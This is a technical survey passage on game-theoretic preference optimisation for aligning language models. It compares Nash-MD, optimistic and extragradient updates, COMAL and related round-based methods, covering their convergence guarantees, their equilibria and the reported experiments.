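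At η = 1/τ, the old policy drops out of the formula and each update is an exact best response to the last policy. Repeated best responses at τ = 0.05 circled the equilibrium of the running example without approaching it because η = 20 is too large. With a uniform reference policy, ω is about 0.102 there, so the condition for convergence requires η below about 7.8. At η = 1, the deviation from equilibrium shrinks by about 4.5% per step.

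The local calculation doesn't show how long the policy takes to come near the equilibrium. Munos and colleagues report a global result for MTPO, an algorithm for multi-turn conversations that uses the same update. Its last iterate converges to the regularised equilibrium at a speed that depends on the inverse of the smallest non-zero probability under μ. This guarantee is nearly useless for a language model, because even a response of 100 tokens, each with probability 1/2, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰.

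### Nash-MD: playing against a mixture

Munos and colleagues removed this dependence by changing the opponent. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, forms a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies,

ν(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ),

and then takes a multiplicative-weights step that starts from ν and plays against ν:

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ ν(y) exp(η P(y ≻ ν)).

The penalised update above also starts from ν, but it uses πₜ as the opponent. Using ν as both the starting point and the opponent makes two terms cancel in the analysis, which involves the regularised equilibrium π_τ.

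1. Moving from πₜ to ν changes the distance from equilibrium in a known way: KL(π_τ, ν) is at most (1 − ητ) KL(π_τ, πₜ) + ητ[KL(π_τ, μ) − KL(ν, μ)].
2. The step from ν then reduces the distance by η[P(π_τ ≻ ν) − 1/2], up to an error of order η².
3. The equilibrium guarantee for the regularised game says that P(π_τ ≻ ν) − 1/2 is at least τ[KL(π_τ, μ) − KL(ν, μ)]. The reduction in step 2 therefore covers the bracket in step 1.

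What remains is

KL(π_τ, πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π_τ, πₜ) + 2η².

If the step size at step t is 2/(τ(t + 2)), the final policy satisfies KL(π_τ, π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1)). The bound does not depend on the smallest probability under μ, and the algorithm needs only the current model and the reference model.

However, the constant is large, and at τ = 0.1 the bound is 800/(T + 1). In the running example, the uniform policy starts only about 0.05 from the regularised equilibrium, so the theorem does not guarantee any improvement until about step 16,000.

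### Nash-MD-PG and IPO-MD

A language model can't take the Nash-MD step exactly, since it has no separate parameter for each response. The policy-gradient form, Nash-MD-PG, follows a sampled direction instead:

∇log π(y) [P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 − τ log(π(y)/μ(y))].

Here y comes from the current policy π and y′ from the mixture π^(1−β) μ^β, where μ is the reference policy. The mixing weight β can now be set freely instead of being fixed at ητ. At β = 0 the method is self-play, and at β = 1 it trains a best response to μ.

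IPO-MD, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* introduced, keeps the IPO loss and draws both responses from the same mixture. It stops where Nash-MD-PG stops, at a policy that satisfies

π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ ν)/τ), with ν ∝ π^(1−β) μ^β.

This π is a best response to ν rather than to itself, so for β above zero it usually isn't the regularised equilibrium. Raising both sides to the power 1 − β and multiplying by μ^β gives ν(y) ∝ μ(y) exp((1 − β) P(y ≻ ν)/τ). The mixed policy ν is therefore the regularised equilibrium for a stronger penalty, τ/(1 − β). The table lists the fixed points of the running example for τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy.

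| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 (regularised equilibrium) | 0.437 | 0.196 | 0.366 |
| β = 0.125, trained policy | 0.452 | 0.191 | 0.357 |
| β = 0.125, mixed policy | 0.438 | 0.206 | 0.356 |
| β = 1 (best response to μ) | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 |

A developer who wants the equilibrium at τ = 0.1 with β = 0.125 could train at τ = 0.0875 and deploy the mixed policy. This requires running two models for every token, and the result is only approximate because normalising the mixture over whole responses is infeasible. Both algorithms instead mix the two models' next-token logits, which gives a different distribution.

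Nash-MD-PG and IPO-MD share a fixed point but approach it differently. Nash-MD-PG weights each response's error by its probability under π, while IPO-MD uses its probability under ν. If a response has probability 0.001 under π and 1/3 under μ, mixing with β = 0.125 roughly doubles its weight, so a response whose probability has fallen close to zero during training recovers somewhat faster under IPO-MD. IPO-MD also subtracts the average error under ν from each error. The paper's gradient formula omits this centring, which is harmless only when β = 0.

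The convergence theorem covers neither Nash-MD-PG nor IPO-MD, and the evidence that mixing helps is weak. In a summarisation experiment by Munos and colleagues, with a large language model as judge, Nash-MD-PG beat self-play 59% of the time with β = 0.125 but only 50.4% of the time with β = 0.25. They used the same hyperparameters for every method instead of tuning each one. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* did tune each method, and IPO-MD lost to online IPO by 48.5% to 51.5%, a difference within the variation between runs.

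### Optimistic updates: predicting the next opponent

Plain self-play moves away from the equilibrium because each step uses outdated win rates. The step from πₜ to πₜ₊₁ rewards responses for beating πₜ, which is about to change. If the step could use rₜ₊₁, the win rates against πₜ₊₁, it would move towards the equilibrium by about as much as the plain step moves away from it. These win rates aren't known in advance, but they can be estimated.

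Zhang and colleagues estimate it from the recent past. Their Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO) keeps an auxiliary policy π′ and alternates two updates:

πₜ(y) ∝ π′ₜ(y) exp(η rₜ₋₁(y)),

π′ₜ₊₁(y) ∝ π′ₜ(y) exp(η rₜ(y)).

The first uses the last win rates as a prediction, and the second records the actual ones. Eliminating π′ leaves

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) exp(η[2rₜ(y) − rₜ₋₁(y)]),

which extends the latest change in the win rates one step forward. In the running example the first update has no history to extend, so it is a plain step of double length and treats B and C alike. The second gives (0.403, 0.290, 0.307), with C ahead of B.

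Better prediction also improves the regret bound. The prediction error is the change in win rates, rₜ − rₜ₋₁, which is small when the policy barely moves. The analysis contains a negative term that grows with the policy's movement, and in self-play this term cancels the prediction errors. The duality gap of the average policy then falls in proportion to 1/T, compared with 1/√T for the plain update.

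Zhang and colleagues state the bound as 4√D/T, but the standard argument gives 4D/T at their step size, which is 1/2 whenever D exceeds 1/4. The smaller bound fails in a game with a million equally likely responses, one of which beats all the others with certainty while the rest tie. After 40 updates, the average policy still has a gap above 0.99, whereas 4√D/T is 0.37. The corrected bound still shrinks in proportion to 1/T. For three responses, it guarantees a gap of at most 0.05 after 88 updates, while the plain method needs 7,000 for the same guarantee.

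Like the plain bound, this one covers the average policy, but ONPO outputs the last one. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) partly justifies this choice. It studies the same update under the name optimistic multiplicative weights and proves that the last policy converges to an equilibrium of the original game if some equilibrium gives every response positive probability. Convergence is linear only after a burn-in period. If there are several equilibria, the limit is the one closest to the starting policy in KL divergence.

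The burn-in can be very long. Its bound grows with the inverse sixth power of ε, the smallest probability in the limiting equilibrium. In the running example, ε is 1/6, and at η = 1 the bound is about 77,000 steps, ignoring an unspecified constant. An earlier bound was far larger, with a factor of exp(4 log(n)/ε) for n responses, or about 3 × 10¹¹ here. Near equilibrium, the example converges faster than either bound suggests, with the deviation shrinking by about 0.5% per step.

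The full-support condition is the larger obstacle. No equilibrium uses a response that loses to all the others, and a language model can produce any number of meaningless strings that lose to every sensible answer. Chen and colleagues also cite Cai and others, who showed that last-iterate convergence can be arbitrarily slow for a class of algorithms that includes this one, even with two actions per player.

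For the unpenalised case, *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) proves linear last-iterate convergence for a family of optimistic updates in harmonic games, a class of games of conflicting interests that includes rock-paper-scissors. The result allows more than two players, requires a regularity condition on the game, and also holds for the extragradient version of the update.

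### EGPO: trying the step first

An extragradient method estimates rₜ₊₁ by taking a trial step. It computes where the plain update would lead, measures win rates against that trial policy, then returns to the starting point and takes the real step with those win rates. Extragradient preference optimisation (EGPO), by Zhou and colleagues, applies this to the regularised game. Written in logits θ, with Pπ for the win rates against π, the two steps are

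θ̂ₜ = (1 − ητ)θₜ + ητθ_μ + ηPπₜ,

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ητ)θₜ + ητθ_μ + ηPπ̂ₜ,

where π̂ₜ is the policy with logits θ̂ₜ.

In the running example, with no penalty and η = 1, the trial step from the uniform policy is the same as the plain step and gives (0.356, 0.322, 0.322). Against this trial policy, A wins 56.4% of the time, B 45.8% and C 47.1%. C now does better than B because the trial policy chooses A more often, and C beats A. Updating the uniform policy with these win rates gives the extragradient step.

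| | A | B | C | KL(π*, π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.0872 |
| Plain step | 0.356 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.0883 |
| Extragradient step | 0.356 | 0.320 | 0.324 | 0.0861 |
| Original equilibrium | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0 |

The tiny differences in probability change the sign of the drift. πₜ loses to the trial policy by about η times the variance of the win rates, which contributes −η² times the variance to the change in KL divergence. The exponential's curvature still adds η²/2 times the variance, so the divergence falls by about as much as it rises under the plain update. Close to the equilibrium, the deviation shrinks by about 27% per circuit, whereas it grows by 37% under the plain update.

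To turn the two steps into training steps, Zhou and colleagues use their generalised IPO loss with uniformly drawn pairs. For n responses, its gradient at θₜ is

(4/n)(θₜ − θ_μ − Pν/τ),

up to a constant that doesn't change the policy. A gradient step of size ητn/4 adds −ητ(θₜ − θ_μ) + ηPν to the logits, which is the trial step when the opponent ν is πₜ and the real step when it is π̂ₜ. Both gradients are evaluated at θₜ, and only the opponent changes.

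This form avoids nested optimisation. ONPO defines each new policy as the minimiser of a squared loss on a batch of judged pairs. Developers approximate that minimiser with a limited number of gradient steps, which introduces an error that the convergence proof does not cover. An EGPO update is defined as two gradient steps. The penalised plain update and Nash-MD can take the same form with one gradient step each, with πₜ as the opponent in the plain update and the mixture as the opponent in Nash-MD.

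For step sizes up to 1/(τ + 2n + 1), Zhou and colleagues prove that

E[KL(π_τ, π_T)] ≤ (1 − ητ)^T KL(π_τ, π₀) + 4σ² log(3n)/τ,

where σ² measures the noise in the estimated win rates. With exact updates the second term vanishes and convergence is linear. For three responses at τ = 0.1, the largest permitted step is about 0.14, and the bound halves every 49 updates. Noise leaves the rate unchanged but adds a floor that further training can't remove. Larger batches of judgements lower it.

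The cap on the step size seems to be an artefact of the proof, although it appears prohibitive for a language model, where n is astronomically large. The proof bounds a product involving the preference matrix by the number of responses, when the largest entry of the matrix, which is at most 1, would be enough. The floor is harder to dismiss. For responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, log(3n) is about 1,083, and at τ = 0.1 the floor is roughly 43,000σ².

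The same algorithm can approximate the original equilibrium. If the reference policy is uniform, removing the penalty changes the duality gap by at most 2τ log n. With τ = ε/(4 log n), exact updates bring the last policy's original duality gap below ε in a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηε), up to logarithmic factors. The developer has to choose ε in advance because the policy converges to the regularised equilibrium for the corresponding τ. Other methods approach the original equilibrium by updating the reference policy during training.

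### The guarantees side by side

All of these guarantees assume a separate parameter for each response, and only EGPO's allows for noisy updates.

| Update | Equilibrium | Which policy | Rate | Effect of noise | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no penalty | Original | Average | Gap falls as 1/√T | Not analysed | Zhang and colleagues |
| Plain, with penalty | Regularised | Last | Depends on the smallest probability under μ | Not stated | Munos and colleagues, on MTPO |
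| Nash-MD, falling step size | Regularised | Last | KL falls as 1/T | Not analysed | Munos and colleagues |
| Nash-MD-PG, IPO-MD | Regularised at τ/(1−β), for the mixed policy | Fixed point only | None proved | Not analysed | *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* |
| Optimistic (ONPO) | Original | Average | Gap falls as 1/T | Not analysed | Zhang and colleagues |
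| Optimistic, full-support equilibrium | Original | Last | Linear after burn-in | Not analysed | Chen and colleagues |
| EGPO | Regularised | Last | KL bound shrinks by 1 − ητ per update | Floor proportional to σ² | Zhou and colleagues |
| EGPO, uniform μ and small τ | Original, within ε | Last | About 1/ε updates | Exact updates only | Zhou and colleagues |

A similar table by Zhou and colleagues lists only average-iterate convergence for the penalised plain update. This contradicts the MTPO result and their own simulations, discussed next.

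### Simulated games and neural networks

In the ten-response simulations by Zhou and colleagues, EGPO's regularised duality gap fell in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as expected from the theorem for exact updates. EGPO outperformed the other methods by the widest margin at τ = 0.01. At larger τ, the penalised plain update did about as well with one gradient per update instead of EGPO's two. This fits the local analysis, where the penalty's inward pull is of order ητ and the drift that EGPO corrects is only of order η².

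Nash-MD also converged linearly, but to a gap above zero. Zhou and colleagues take this as confirmation of the Nash-MD theorem, which leaves a residual of up to 2η/τ for a constant step size. But their simulations fixed the mixing weight at 0.125, and with a fixed weight Nash-MD has the same shifted fixed point as IPO-MD. A smaller step size wouldn't remove the part of the gap caused by this shift. Nash-MD-PG converged only when τ was large.

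The theory assumes a tabular policy, where a gradient step changes each logit by exactly the intended amount. This is the first assumption to fail with a neural network, because responses and prompts share parameters. A step that raises the logit of C after one prompt also changes the logits of A and B, as well as the answers to other prompts. The extragradient correction in the running example moved only 0.002 of probability from B to C, so side effects of that size could cancel it.

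Exact updates aren't possible in practice either. The theorem on noise assumes an unbiased estimate of every response's win rate, with independent errors, but a training batch contains only a few sampled responses per prompt and provides no direct information about the rest. Sampling pairs uniformly is also infeasible. Zhou and colleagues ran simulations with a small network choosing among 100 responses, and with gradients estimated from 100 samples, but their theorems don't cover the network. They also trained a 2-billion-parameter language model, sampling responses at a high temperature instead of uniformly, and EGPO beat the baselines.

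## Aiming at the regularised or the original equilibrium

Training with a fixed KL penalty leads, at best, to the regularised equilibrium. This can differ noticeably from the original equilibrium, which wins at least half the time against every policy. To reach the original equilibrium, a designer has to weaken the penalty, move the reference policy during training, or use an update that converges without a penalty.

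### How far apart the two can be

The table follows the regularised equilibrium of the running example as the penalty weakens, with a uniform reference policy.

| τ | A | B | C | Best opposing response | Its win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.356 | 0.320 | 0.324 | A | 56.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.437 | 0.196 | 0.366 | A | 52.2% |
| 0.055 | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.417 | A or C | 50.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.352 | 0.161 | 0.487 | C | 50.3% |
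| 0 (original) | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.500 | any | 50% |

As the penalty weakens, A's probability rises to about 0.44 and then falls back to 1/3, so the policy doesn't move straight towards the original equilibrium. A has the best record against a nearly uniform policy, and C becomes valuable only once the policy favours A. C's probability overtakes A's at τ ≈ 0.055, so developers who choose τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.01 would get policies that favour different responses.

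The loss in win rate is small here because the reference policy gives every response a reasonable probability. It can be much larger when the reference rarely produces the better response. Suppose there are two responses, y and an alternative, and 90% of judges prefer y, but the odds of y under μ are e^(−10), or about 1 to 22,000. At τ = 0.1 the penalised game multiplies those odds by e^4, so y has a probability of 0.25% at the regularised equilibrium. A policy that always answers y beats that equilibrium 90% of the time.

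The guarantee of the regularised game implies that any single response y beats π_τ with probability at most 1/2 + τ log(1/μ(y)). At τ = 0.1, this bound is 61% for a response with μ(y) = 1/3, but it reaches 100% once μ(y) falls to e^(−5), about 0.7%. For a language model, almost any response of more than a few words has a lower probability than that under μ, so the bound rules out very little.

### What the penalty buys

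The regularised equilibrium π_τ is unique and stays close to the reference policy μ. Its KL divergence from μ is never larger than that of an original equilibrium π*. No policy is preferred to π* more than half the time, so P(π_τ ≻ π*) ≤ 1/2. Substituting π* into the regularised game's equilibrium guarantee then gives KL(π_τ, μ) ≤ KL(π*, μ).

The penalty also makes training stable. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) proves that the penalised self-play update reaches π_τ at a linear rate if the step size η is at most τ/(τ² + 0.5). Each step then multiplies the bound on the KL divergence from π_τ by 1 − ητ/2.

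### Making the penalty small

The most direct way to approach the original equilibrium is to keep the reference fixed and choose a small τ, but this slows convergence. Under the theorem of Liu and colleagues, the largest permitted step size at τ = 0.1 is about 0.2, and the bound halves every 70 steps. At τ = 0.01 the largest step size is 0.02, and halving takes about 6,900 steps. The rate depends on the product of η and τ, and the largest permitted η shrinks with τ, so a penalty ten times weaker requires a hundred times as many steps. To get within ε of the original equilibrium, τ has to be proportional to ε, and the number of steps grows roughly as 1/ε². EGPO needs only about 1/ε steps because its step size doesn't have to shrink with τ.

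Lowering τ without also lowering the step size may prevent convergence. Leal (2026), in *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, tested a range of fixed penalty strengths in Kuhn poker, a three-card game with known equilibria. Weaker penalties brought the policy closer to an original equilibrium, but below a strength of about 0.2 the policy began to cycle and its exploitability rose sharply. Leal concludes that annealing the penalty can't close the gap to an original equilibrium. That conclusion is too strong for a preference game with exact updates, where a small enough step size gives convergence at any positive τ, though perhaps very slowly.

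### Replacing the reference with the current policy

The penalty can stay strong if its centre moves. Liu and colleagues call their method the Convergent Meta Alignment Algorithm (COMAL). Each round finds the regularised equilibrium with the current policy as reference, and the result becomes the reference for the next round:

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) exp(P(y ≻ πₜ₊₁)/τ).

This update looks like plain self-play with step size 1/τ, except that it uses win rates against the new policy. Optimistic and extragradient updates estimate these win rates, while COMAL solves for them. Numerical analysts call this a proximal-point step.

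The effect on the distance from an original equilibrium π* follows in three steps.

1. Take the logarithm of the update and average it under πₜ₊₁. A policy wins half the time against itself, so the normalising constant contributes exactly KL(πₜ₊₁, πₜ).
2. Average the same logarithm under π*. This gives KL(π*, πₜ) − KL(π*, πₜ₊₁) = [P(π* ≻ πₜ₊₁) − 1/2]/τ + KL(πₜ₊₁, πₜ).
3. Neither term on the right is negative, because π* wins at least half the time against any policy.

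So for any τ above zero, every round brings the policy closer to the original equilibrium. In the running example, with τ = 0.1 and a uniform initial policy, the divergence roughly halves each round.

| Round | A | B | C | KL(π*, π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.087 |
| 1 | 0.437 | 0.196 | 0.366 | 0.038 |
| 2 | 0.428 | 0.133 | 0.439 | 0.019 |
| 3 | 0.374 | 0.120 | 0.506 | 0.010 |
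| 4 | 0.327 | 0.133 | 0.540 | 0.005 |

At τ = 1 each round is easier to solve, but near the equilibrium it removes only about 1% of the divergence.

The convergence theorem of Liu and colleagues assumes that some original equilibrium policy can produce every response the starting policy can. The inequality above requires only that the starting policy can produce every response π* can. Liu and colleagues also prove convergence when each round is solved approximately, as long as the round makes enough progress.

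In a simulation with three responses whose preferences form a cycle, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, COMAL was the only one of five methods to reach the original equilibrium. Three others circled away from it, and Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO), a method for the regularised game, settled at a constant distance from it.

Liu and colleagues then trained two language models on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The judge was an equal mixture of two reward models, and a single Bradley–Terry reward generally can't reproduce the mixture's preferences. They ran 18 iterations of INPO and replaced the reference after every six. The same judge scored the models' responses to AlpacaEval prompts.

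| COMAL's win rate against | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| DPO, one pass | 78.6% | 79.5% |
| Iterative IPO, best checkpoint | 60.2% | 56.9% |
| INPO, best checkpoint | 64.2% | 57.9% |

Iterative IPO beat the Llama starting model 94.2% of the time, compared with 90.4% for COMAL, but it lost to COMAL head to head. This is what we would expect if COMAL is closer to the equilibrium, because an equilibrium policy isn't necessarily the best reply to a weak opponent.

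The Llama runs don't isolate the effect of moving the reference, because after the sixth iteration COMAL also used a penalty fifty times stronger, and no baseline made the same switch. The Qwen runs kept the same penalty strength throughout, so their smaller margins are better evidence of that effect. The settings were also far outside the range the theorem covers. In the first Llama round, τ was about 0.0007. The theorem allows a step size η of about 0.001 for that τ, but the runs used η = 500.

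### Magnetic Preference Optimization

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, derive the same two-level scheme from a general algorithm called magnetic mirror descent. Each inner step maximises the win rate against the current policy πₖ minus τ KL(π, μ) minus KL(π, πₖ)/η, where the reference policy μ is the "magnet". This is the penalised self-play update with step size η/(1 + ητ) instead of η. For a small enough η, each step divides the bound on the distance from the regularised equilibrium by 1 + ητ. Wang and colleagues prove that if each regularised equilibrium becomes the magnet for the next game, these equilibria converge to an equilibrium of the original game. They state this for any starting policy that gives every response some probability, without requiring a full-support equilibrium.

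The practical algorithm departs from the theorem by replacing both the magnet and the opponent with the current policy every Tₖ steps and holding both fixed in between. If training solves such a round completely, the result is the best response to the old policy, with the old policy as reference. This is plain self-play with step size 1/τ, whose last policy drifts away from a mixed equilibrium. A run of three or four rounds is too short to show whether the policy circles the equilibrium.

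Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, on safety prompts for three rounds of self-play. GPT-4o preferred the trained model to the starting model in 51.8% of comparisons after the first round, 69.9% after the second and 79.5% after the third. It preferred a version trained on the same number of prompts without self-play to the starting model in 30.1% of comparisons. On one of the two test sets, a separate cost model, which gives safer answers lower scores, scored the starting model at 6.4, the third-round model at −11.4 and the version without self-play at −4.2. On Llama-3-8B, four rounds raised the average score on a set of general benchmarks only from 33.2 to 34.0.

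In an ablation, a fixed reference did clearly worse than a moving one. Wang and colleagues take this to confirm that the original equilibrium is the better target, but a moving reference also lets the policy move further from its starting point. After k rounds with regularisation strength τ, the log-ratio between two responses' probabilities can change by up to k/τ, the same limit as for a single game with strength τ/k. Testing a fixed reference with a smaller τ would be necessary to separate the two explanations.

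### Keeping the old reference as a second anchor

A moving reference can also be used only for stability. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) aims at the regularised equilibrium π_τ and keeps the original reference μ, but adds a second penalty, of strength τ′, for moving away from the previous round's policy. Each round is then a game with total regularisation strength τ + τ′, whose reference is a geometric mixture of μ and the previous policy. The second penalty vanishes once the policy stops changing, so the method settles at π_τ.

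The motivation comes from the paper's analysis of online IPO with shared parameters. The proof that its last policy converges requires τ to exceed a threshold that depends on the network and the reference policy. The second anchor removes this condition because τ′ can provide the remaining regularisation. If each round is solved exactly, the bound on KL(π_τ, πₖ) shrinks by a factor of 1 + τ/(2τ′) per round. At τ′ = 10τ this factor is 1.05, so the bound halves about every 14 rounds.

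The practical version, Nash Prox, changes the online IPO loss to

(h̃(y⁺, y⁻) − 1/(2(τ + τ′)))²,

where h̃ is a weighted average of two log-ratio gaps, one relative to μ with weight τ/(τ + τ′) and one relative to the moving anchor with weight τ′/(τ + τ′). The anchor's parameters are an exponential moving average of the model's own, which avoids separate rounds.

Tiapkin and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B with a 2-billion-parameter judge and evaluated it with a different 27-billion-parameter judge. Nash Prox beat online IPO 56.3% of the time and online DPO 53.4%, each with a margin of error of 1.7 points. Online IPO targets the same equilibrium as Nash Prox, so the 56.3% is evidence about stability, not about which equilibrium is preferable.

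### A running average as the reference

Instead of replacing the reference in jumps, Savcı (2026), in *GARIP*, uses the average of all past policies. The method is for two-player zero-sum games in general. An optimistic step first produces an intermediate policy π̂, and the update then mixes it with the running average π̄ₜ:

πₜ₊₁ = (1 − β)π̂ + βπ̄ₜ.

If the policy stops moving, its average converges to it and no longer pulls on it. Every fixed point that gives all responses positive probability is therefore an equilibrium of the original game, even though β never shrinks. Savcı proves convergence only from starting points near the equilibrium. For small β, convergence from any starting point is a conjecture. In larger games with a large β, the policy and its average can converge to the same exploitable policy and stop there. This can happen in games that the optimistic update solves without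 an anchor.

The main comparison is with Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), which resets its reference to the current policy every K steps. DeepMind used R-NaD to train DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego. In random games with ten actions per player, exploitability after 5,000 steps was 0.003 for the running average and 0.094 for R-NaD, both at their default settings, and 0.121 with a fixed reference. With tuning, the running average and R-NaD tied.

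Savcı argues that an exponential running average is easier to tune than R-NaD's reference, which is held fixed for K steps at a time. The fixed reference is K/2 steps out of date on average and K steps at worst, while the running average has a constant lag. In a simple video game, with the average lag set to 100 steps for both, R-NaD collapsed into an exploitable policy in 10 of 40 runs and the running average in none. Over the whole range of settings, R-NaD collapsed in 32% of runs and the running average in 25%, a difference within statistical error. None of these experiments used a language model.

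### Dropping the penalty

Optimistic multiplicative weights, the update behind ONPO, uses no reference policy. It predicts the next win rates from the last ones, so each update needs one new set of judgements, while EGPO needs two. Chen and colleagues implement the two steps of the optimistic update as gradient steps on the generalised IPO loss. They use the current policy as the loss's reference, which makes the penalty's contribution zero.

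The burn-in phase before linear convergence is long when some responses have become rare. Suppose training has pushed a response down to a probability of e^(−20) and it now wins 55% of the time against the current policy. At η = 1 its logit gains about 0.05 per step, so it needs around 400 steps to become likely again. A 100-token response with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ would need about 1,400 steps.

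The full-support condition, that some equilibrium uses every response, requires every response to win exactly half the time against that equilibrium. For an even number of responses, almost no preference table has a policy with that property. The condition also fails whenever there is a Condorcet winner, although such games can be easy. With two responses, for example, each step adds η(p − 1/2) to the log-odds of the better one, and the policy converges. The algorithm can therefore converge where the theorem doesn't apply, but its behaviour there is less well understood.

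Chen and colleagues tested games with 10 responses, each with its own parameter, and games with 100 responses, using a small neural network. They built most of the games to have a full-support equilibrium. In the smaller games, the optimistic method's duality gap always fell linearly, while methods with a penalty of 0.001 stalled at a gap set by the penalty. The optimistic method also did best with the network. Three methods that solve an inner optimisation problem failed to converge with ten inner steps per update. Chen and colleagues did not test a language model because they lacked the computing resources.

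### Which equilibrium, when there are several

Without a penalty, the equilibrium may not be unique if there are ties, although Wang and colleagues describe it as unique. Suppose judges treat C and its paraphrase C′ exactly alike. Any split of C's probability of 1/2 between the two is then an original equilibrium. C and C′ have the same win rate at every step, so updates that multiply probabilities by win rates don't change the ratio between their probabilities. If the reference policy produces them equally often, each ends with 0.25. If it produces C nine times as often as C′, C ends with 0.45 and C′ with 0.05.

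The training method selects the equilibrium closest to its starting policy in KL divergence. Chen and colleagues prove this for optimistic multiplicative weights whenever the method converges and a full-support equilibrium exists. The identity for COMAL gives the same result under that condition. Every original equilibrium then wins exactly half the time against any policy, so the first term on the right of the identity is zero. Each round therefore reduces the distance to all of the equilibria by the same amount, and the one nearest at the start remains the nearest. A fixed reference with a vanishing τ also leads to the equilibrium closest to μ, because π_τ is never further from μ than any original equilibrium is.

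Leal tested which equilibrium R-NaD reaches in 180 random two-player games with known sets of equilibria. R-NaD started from a uniform reference, for which the closest equilibrium is the most random one. Leal compared it with CFR+, a poker algorithm that deploys an average of past strategies. In the 162 games where both methods converged, R-NaD always reached the most random equilibrium, while CFR+ reached a less random one in 94% of them. In one further game, averaging the policies of plain self-play led to an even less random equilibrium. Leal conjectures that R-NaD always selects the equilibrium closest to its initial reference. The evidence is weaker for non-uniform references, since in Kuhn poker the equilibrium R-NaD reached moved with the reference but didn't exactly match the closest one.

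The choice of equilibrium doesn't affect the payoff against a perfect opponent. Against flawed opponents, the payoffs of the selected equilibria in these games differed by less than 0.02. For a language model, the choice could affect style more than win rate, because the model keeps its initial style where judges are indifferent.

### Leaving the reference when the judge is imperfect

The argument for aiming at the original equilibrium is that there is no particular reason to think the reference policy is right. Its behaviour comes from the text and example answers used in earlier training, and the penalty keeps the new policy close to that behaviour even where most judges dislike it. This argument holds even when the estimated preferences contain small errors. If every estimated win probability is within 0.02 of the true value, the equilibrium of the estimated game still wins at least 48%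 of the time against any policy.

Errors are unlikely to be that even. A preference model learns from responses that some model wrote, and its estimates for other strings can be badly wrong. Suppose the running example also includes a meaningless string D. Judges would prefer D to A, B or C only 5% of the time, but the preference model estimates 55%. D is then the Condorcet winner of the estimated game, and the policy at the original equilibrium always outputs D.

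With a fixed reference that gives D a probability of one in a million and splits the rest evenly, the regularised equilibrium at τ = 0.1 gives D less than two in a million. D gets most of the probability only when τ falls to about 0.004. Updating the reference gradually removes this protection against D. At τ = 0.1, each COMAL round multiplies the odds of D by about 1.65, so D reaches even odds after about 28 rounds. The number of reference updates therefore acts as a second penalty setting, and stopping after a few keeps much of the protection.

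The experiments stay within that range. COMAL's training of a Llama model replaced the reference only a few times. The model also improved when judged by GPT-4, which had no part in its training, with its AlpacaEval score rising from 25.0 to 53.5. Its scores on mathematics and general knowledge didn't fall, but it lost two to three points on coding and reasoning. One-pass DPO kept its reference fixed and lost 14 to 15 points on the coding and reasoning tests, so a fixed reference does not always prevent such losses either.

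Liu and colleagues also saw iterative IPO and INPO deteriorate rapidly on Llama from the seventh iteration when the penalty was weak. INPO had kept its reference fixed. Scores from the training judge itself fell, which suggests unstable optimisation rather than exploitation of the judge's errors, since exploitation would have raised those scores. Testing whether the original equilibrium of a learned preference model is safe to approach would require continuing the reference updates for dozens of rounds and having independent judges score each round.

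## Algorithms that train in rounds: SPO, SPPO, DNO, INPO and MNPO

COMAL holds its reference policy fixed within a round and replaces it between rounds. Most game-based methods for language models also hold the training responses fixed within a round, because generating, judging and training in bulk is easier than switching between them after every gradient step. The methods differ in the quantity they fit in each round and in how much of the equilibrium theory still holds after the fitting.

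### One round, step by step

A round starts from a frozen policy πₜ.

1. The developer samples K responses from πₜ for each of several thousand prompts.
2. A judge compares the responses to each prompt.
3. The developer turns the comparisons into training data, either pairs with a winner or single responses with an estimated win rate.
4. A supervised loss fits πₜ₊₁ to these data, usually in one pass, and πₜ₊₁ becomes the frozen policy of the next round.

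Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, call this batched on-policy training. The responses come from the current policy when a round begins and become outdated as the policy changes. This may do little harm. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, cite a 2025 result by Lanchantin and others, who found that sampling from a copy of the policy updated every few steps worked as well as fully online training. Even with a small model, a three-round run by Tsai and colleagues on about 64,000 prompts made roughly 126,000 calls to GPT-4o and took 35 to 45 hours on four A100 GPUs.

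Each round approximates one multiplicative-weights step, which multiplies πₜ(y) by exp(η rₜ(y)), where rₜ(y) is the win rate of y against πₜ. In logarithms the step is

log(πₜ₊₁(y)/πₜ(y)) = η rₜ(y) − log Zₜ,

where Zₜ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The left side needs only the probabilities that two models assign to a known text, and the judge's comparisons give an estimate of rₜ(y). The step therefore becomes a regression problem, in which training adjusts the network until the left side matches the right on the sampled responses. The obstacle is log Zₜ, a sum over all possible responses. One can approximate it by a constant, or subtract the equation for one response from that for another so that it cancels.

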